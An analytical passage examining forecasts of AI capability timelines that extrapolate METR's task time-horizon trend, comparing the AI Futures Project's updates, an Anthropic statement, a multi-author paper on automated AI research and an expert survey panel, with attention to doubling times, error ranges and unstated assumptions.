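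The new doubling time reflects both measurement and judgement. METR's estimate for models since 2023 fell from 5.4 months on the old suite to 4.3 on the new one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both used values close to the old estimate, and now Kokotajlo's is below the new estimate and Lifland's is above it. Adopting 4.3 months would have moved Kokotajlo's date about 10 months earlier. His choice of 4 months moves it another two or three months earlier, about as much as his cut in the required horizon does. On these figures, new measurements explain about two thirds of the calculated shift, and judgement explains the rest.

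This split assumes that the trend since 2023 is the right one to use. With the December values for everything else, METR's fit to models since 2019 would have put Kokotajlo's forecast at April 2030, and its fit to models since 2024 would have put it 29 months earlier, at November 2027. Choosing between these fits is also a judgement. Much of the drop from 5.4 to 4.3 months came from re-measuring two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the drop is weaker evidence about progress in early 2026 than the timing of the update suggests.

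Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If a model with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes is already very useful to programmers, full automation may need a shorter horizon than he had thought. The inference is sensible, but it doesn't come from the horizon data. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 1.4 times that of Opus 4.5 after less than two and a half months, a doubling time of about 4.7 months.

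The same arithmetic accounts for only 10 months of Lifland's shift, which was at least 20 months in some of his figures. His required horizon stayed the same. The rest must come from other parts of the model or from adjustments outside it, and the April post doesn't separate the two.

In December Kokotajlo already expected that his next revision would shorten his timelines somewhat. But he also thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, because AI companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's measurements have shown no slowdown so far. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added after the April update, is nearly two doublings above that of Opus 4.5, whereas a 5.5-month doubling time would have produced less than one.

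### Where METR's error bars enter

The inputs that AI Futures Project describes don't include METR's intervals for individual models. Its posts refer to METR's trend, new models' horizons and the doubling time that the data points imply. The intervals seem to affect the forecast only indirectly, through the forecasters' judgement about the current doubling time.

Leaving them out makes little difference to Lifland's range, which extends to 2085. With Kokotajlo's April inputs, halving the starting horizon delays the date by two to four months, depending on whether the first doubling also becomes harder. That delay matters somewhat more for Kokotajlo, whose median was just over two years away.

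Error in the present doubling time matters more. METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023 is 3.5 to 5.3 months, and going from one end to the other moves the forecast date by about 15 months under Kokotajlo's December requirement. The December median of 5.5 months was outside that interval. The update posts give only medians for this input, but its distribution should be wider than METR's interval. Lifland wrote in a forum reply that the distribution also covers the possibility that the recent speed-up is temporary, which METR's interval leaves out.

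### August 2026: two more kinds of evidence

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The forecasters therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs, one based on coding speed-up and the other on revenue. Each forecaster combines the three methods using their own weights, and coding speed-up gets the most weight.

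Coding speed-up is the factor by which AI makes an AI company's software engineers faster. A factor of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. In the simplest version, this quantity doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

date = today + D × log2((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Here D is the time it takes for the speed-up minus 1 to double. Kokotajlo's medians are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. Each of the other rows changes one input.

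| Input changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

With only 4.2 doublings left, an error of one month in the doubling time moves the date by about four months, half as much as in the calculation from time horizons. The present speed-up from AI is now the larger source of uncertainty. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4. Using 4 instead of 1.04 as the present speed-up moves the date 31 months earlier.

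The doubling time also depends on surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend raises this to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo argues that employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless their bias had been growing. He still chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that growth is slower.

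The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters then guess the company's revenue when an automated coder first exists. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power goes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect growth to slow and use a current rate of five to seven times a year.

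The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all three methods use the same simulation of effective compute and the same person guessed the inputs to each. The forecasters admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did see the results of the simple speed-up model before he chose his inputs.

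The forecasters also compare events with the AI 2027 scenario. In April they thought events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August about 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to give this comparison some weight.

The August forecasts apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A slowdown imposed by a government would not make them wrong, and anyone who thinks such a slowdown is likely would expect later dates. The condition also complicates comparisons with earlier forecasts. The model's documentation had implied that those earlier forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the issue, and some had explicitly excluded them.

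The August update made the forecasts slightly earlier overall. It also fixed an approximation that ignored how much AI already speeds up research, which had made the simulated dates too early. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecast, one of the forecasters said it had not, because the forecasting model already projects a series of increasingly powerful systems. AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 2 October 2026.

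### How much is guesswork

The AI Futures Project stated from the start that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". It publishes the model partly so that readers can substitute their own guesses. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he doesn't trust the model very much, but trusts no other single method more. His intuition suggested an automated coder within five years. He kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He also mentioned private information, which readers can't check, that pointed to earlier dates.

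Lifland adjusts the model's output more. In December he moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model may contain mistakes and training data may run short. Experience supports this kind of adjustment. In April 2025 his own median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was later than the AI 2027 model's, and after the corrections to that model he thought his own date looked more accurate. In August Halstead also found his model's output too confident, and he raised the probability of an automated coder arriving after January 2035 from a little over 10% to 20%.

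Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have not moved closer together after a year of using the same data and model. Their median dates for an automated coder were about two years apart in April 2026. When a reader raised the persistent gap in August, Lifland called it somewhat concerning.

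## Dates from a survey panel and from trend statements without ranges

The AI Futures forecasters publish probabilities, even though much of their model is guesswork. Two other statements from 2026 extend METR's trend to a date without a range. Experts in a survey gave dates and horizons directly, but the published summary includes little of the spread in their answers.

### Weeks-long tasks in 2027

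Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven. The company writes that if the trend holds, AI could in 2026 manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. It gives no interval for the doubling time or for either date.

A task that takes "weeks" takes at least two working weeks, or 80 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours in February 2026, 2.7 doublings short of that. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches 80 hours in January 2027, so the claim about 2027 would come true almost a year before its deadline. By the end of 2027, the same trend reaches about 630 hours, or nearly four working months. The claim about 2026 had arguably come true before publication, since Anthropic itself cites METR's measurement of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for Claude Mythos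 Preview.

The examples in the text imply a doubling time shorter than four months. Anthropic lists about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about three months each. It lists an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas METR's current estimate is 60 minutes. Readers can't tell which models and years the four-month figure comes from.

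### Months-long research projects by mid-2028

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the June statement.

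The basis is given in an endnote, projecting from METR's doubling time since 2024, about three months, that by the middle of 2028 AI will manage tasks that take an expert several months. The endnote gives no interval, starting horizon or success rate. It also cites the AI 2027 scenario, which isn't independent support because one of the two models behind that scenario's timeline also extends METR's trend.

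If the stated trend holds, the 50% horizon would reach several months well before mid-2028. It would reach three working months, or about 500 hours, in June 2027, after 5.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. By mid-2028 it would be nearly five work-years.

One possible explanation is that Chan and colleagues meant an 80% success rate. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, a three-month doubling time gives April 2028 for three-month tasks and July 2028 for six-month tasks. Their remark that AI could do only "seconds-long tasks in 2023" also suggests a success rate above 50%, since METR gives the first GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Or they may have left a margin, since "by mid-2028" allows for an earlier date.

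### The ranges that METR's errors imply

The table starts both extrapolations from Opus 4.6 and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Two-week tasks, doubling every 4 months | Three-month tasks, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| Starting horizon, 60.6 to 5.3 hours | March 2026 to May 2027 | November 2026 to September 2027 |
| Doubling time, 107 to 161 days (METR's interval since 2023) | November 2026 to April 2027 | September 2027 to June 2028 |
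| Doubling time, 89 to 197 days (METR's fastest and slowest fits) | October 2026 to July 2027 | May 2027 to December 2028 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | February 2028 | April 2028 |

If errors in the starting horizon and in the since-2023 doubling time are independent, the date when the horizon reaches two weeks has a 95% range of about March 2026 to July 2027. The early end, which had already passed when Anthropic published its statement, comes from the top of Opus 4.6's interval, where METR has no tasks. Even METR's slowest fit reaches two weeks in 2027, and the date moves to March 2028 only if that fit is combined with the lowest starting horizon.

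"Weeks in 2027" is therefore fairly safe as a claim about METR's tasks at 50% success. But the text describes tasks that AI systems can "reliably complete", and only a footnote explains that the measure is 50% success. The footnote adds that the trend looks the same at 80%, which is true of the slope, but the original version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter. Starting from Opus 4.6, requiring 80% success delays two-week tasks by 13 months, more than any of the slope errors in the table. Starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 gives November 2027, so the forecast still holds at 80%, but by a much smaller margin than at 50%.

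METR published no interval for the doubling time since 2024, which the mid-2028 date is based on. With a rough interval of 76 to 106 days and the error in the starting horizon, the 95% range for when AI reaches three-month tasks runs from about October 2026 to October 2027, entirely before mid-2028. The fit to all models since 2019 puts the date in December 2028, so the choice of which years to fit again matters more than the sampling error.

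None of this gives a date for the automation of research projects. The endnote is about completing long tasks, while the main text says that AI will automate projects, which normally have less clear goals and feedback than METR's tasks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, partly supports a link between the two. Forecasters treated AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects as informative about an acceleration of AI research. They didn't see AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks as similarly informative, and many expected that by 2027 anyway. A 500-hour horizon on tidy software tasks would be weaker evidence than success at the open-ended projects.

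Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian press report on the paper, repeats the date and says that automation "may" happen by then. It omits the word "tentative" and doesn't mention that the projection extends a trend in task length.

Chan and colleagues also calculate that progress might become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated. This result depends on the returns to research effort, which must stay above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimates they use have central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields, and two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, but they give no range for the year and a half. In their calculation, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If it took 87% as long, the wait would be about two years and eight months.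 Readers also can't add the year and a half to mid-2028, because that period starts from full automation, not from the first months-long projects.

### If the trend does not hold

Both extrapolations assume steady growth. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls because the curve flattens, research judgement doesn't improve with more computing power and data, or chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely but gives no probability, so readers can't use it to work out a range of dates.

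METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which suggests earlier dates instead. If time horizons sped up in proportion from a four-month doubling time, ten more doublings would take 31 months with a 1.3-times speedup and 13 months with a 3-times speedup. It isn't clear that time horizons would speed up in proportion, since METR's estimate isn't based on them.

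In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now think such a system will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That range is for a different milestone and seems to be the spread between forecasters. For the AI researcher, "likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and a single year that all the forecasters agree on looks more certain than either. Both milestones also require more than the automated coder in the group's earlier forecasts.

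### A range from three uncertain inputs

A commenter on titotal's critique of AI 2027 mentions another forecast based on METR's data, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance of 2027. Many combinations of inputs could produce those two figures, so judging them requires the distributions of the starting horizon, doubling time and required horizon.

A simple calculation shows what such distributions do to a date:

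| Input | Median | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 50% horizon, February 2026 | 12 hours | Standard deviation of 0.9 doublings |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 80% range of 2.7 to 6 months |
| Required 50% horizon | About 1,800 hours (11 working months) | 80% range of 167 to 20,000 hours |

If the errors are independent and lognormal and the doubling time stays constant during the forecast, the median date is June 2028, with an 80% range from about February 2027 to May 2030. The required horizon accounts for a little over half of the variance, the doubling time for about two fifths, and the starting horizon for 6%.

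These inputs are illustrative, but the median happens to match the mid-2028 date in Chan and colleagues. A date of "mid-2028" given without a range can therefore stand for a range more than three years wide, not counting uncertainty about the growth curve. The median would move to mid-2030 if the doubling time were about 7.5 months, or if the required horizon were about 60 work-years. New measurements of the trend could test the assumed doubling time within a year or so, but not the required horizon.

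### The panel's forecasts

Survey answers can reflect doubts that no formula includes, because each respondent weighs the evidence privately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

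Two questions concerned METR's 80% horizon, and the best reading when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI reaches 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was within 10% of the experts' median of 3.4 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months each, which matches METR's old doubling time. At four months per doubling, the best horizon would have been about 6.4 hours by December.

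The experts' two medians are hard to reconcile. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years or more. Medians from separate questions needn't describe any one person's view, but the gap is large. From the Mythos reading, 8 hours is only 1.4 doublings away, or five to nine months at METR's doubling times of 4 to 6.5 months.

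Some experts may expect progress to slow sharply. Others may doubt that METR will be able to measure an 8-hour horizon at 80% success, given how few long tasks it has. The published summary doesn't separate these two views. A survey could separate them by asking first whether METR will publish a usable figure, and then what the figure would be if it did.

METR added no model to its series between May and early October. If the 3.1-hour reading is still the highest at the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast for that year will seem accurate even if newer, unmeasured models have far longer horizons.

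The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians without quartiles for both horizon questions, so the difference between 3.4 and 3.5 hours can look more meaningful than it is. It writes in a heading that experts "predict" 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, but the median expert gave that a 50% chance.

The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. If the variation in the horizon answers splits the same way, the full range would be about 1.4 times as wide as one based only on the spread of individual medians. Doubt about measurement could contribute to both components, and neither isolates it.

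#### The date for general AI

The survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

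"AGI by 2050" therefore leaves out two conditions. The date assumes that the panel will agree this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Allowing for that, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, if probability accumulates evenly between 2050 and 2065. The date also depends on the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology or run ahead of it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers, including titotal, objected to how it had presented another question that depended on the panel's opinion, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

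The expert panel put AGI in 2050, twenty years after 80% success on eight-hour software tasks. A system could pass the eight-hour mark without meeting the AGI definition for any occupation, and an automated coder would meet it for only part of one occupation. Comparing the panel's 2050 with Anthropic's 2027 therefore gives little evidence about which of them is more optimistic about the trend.
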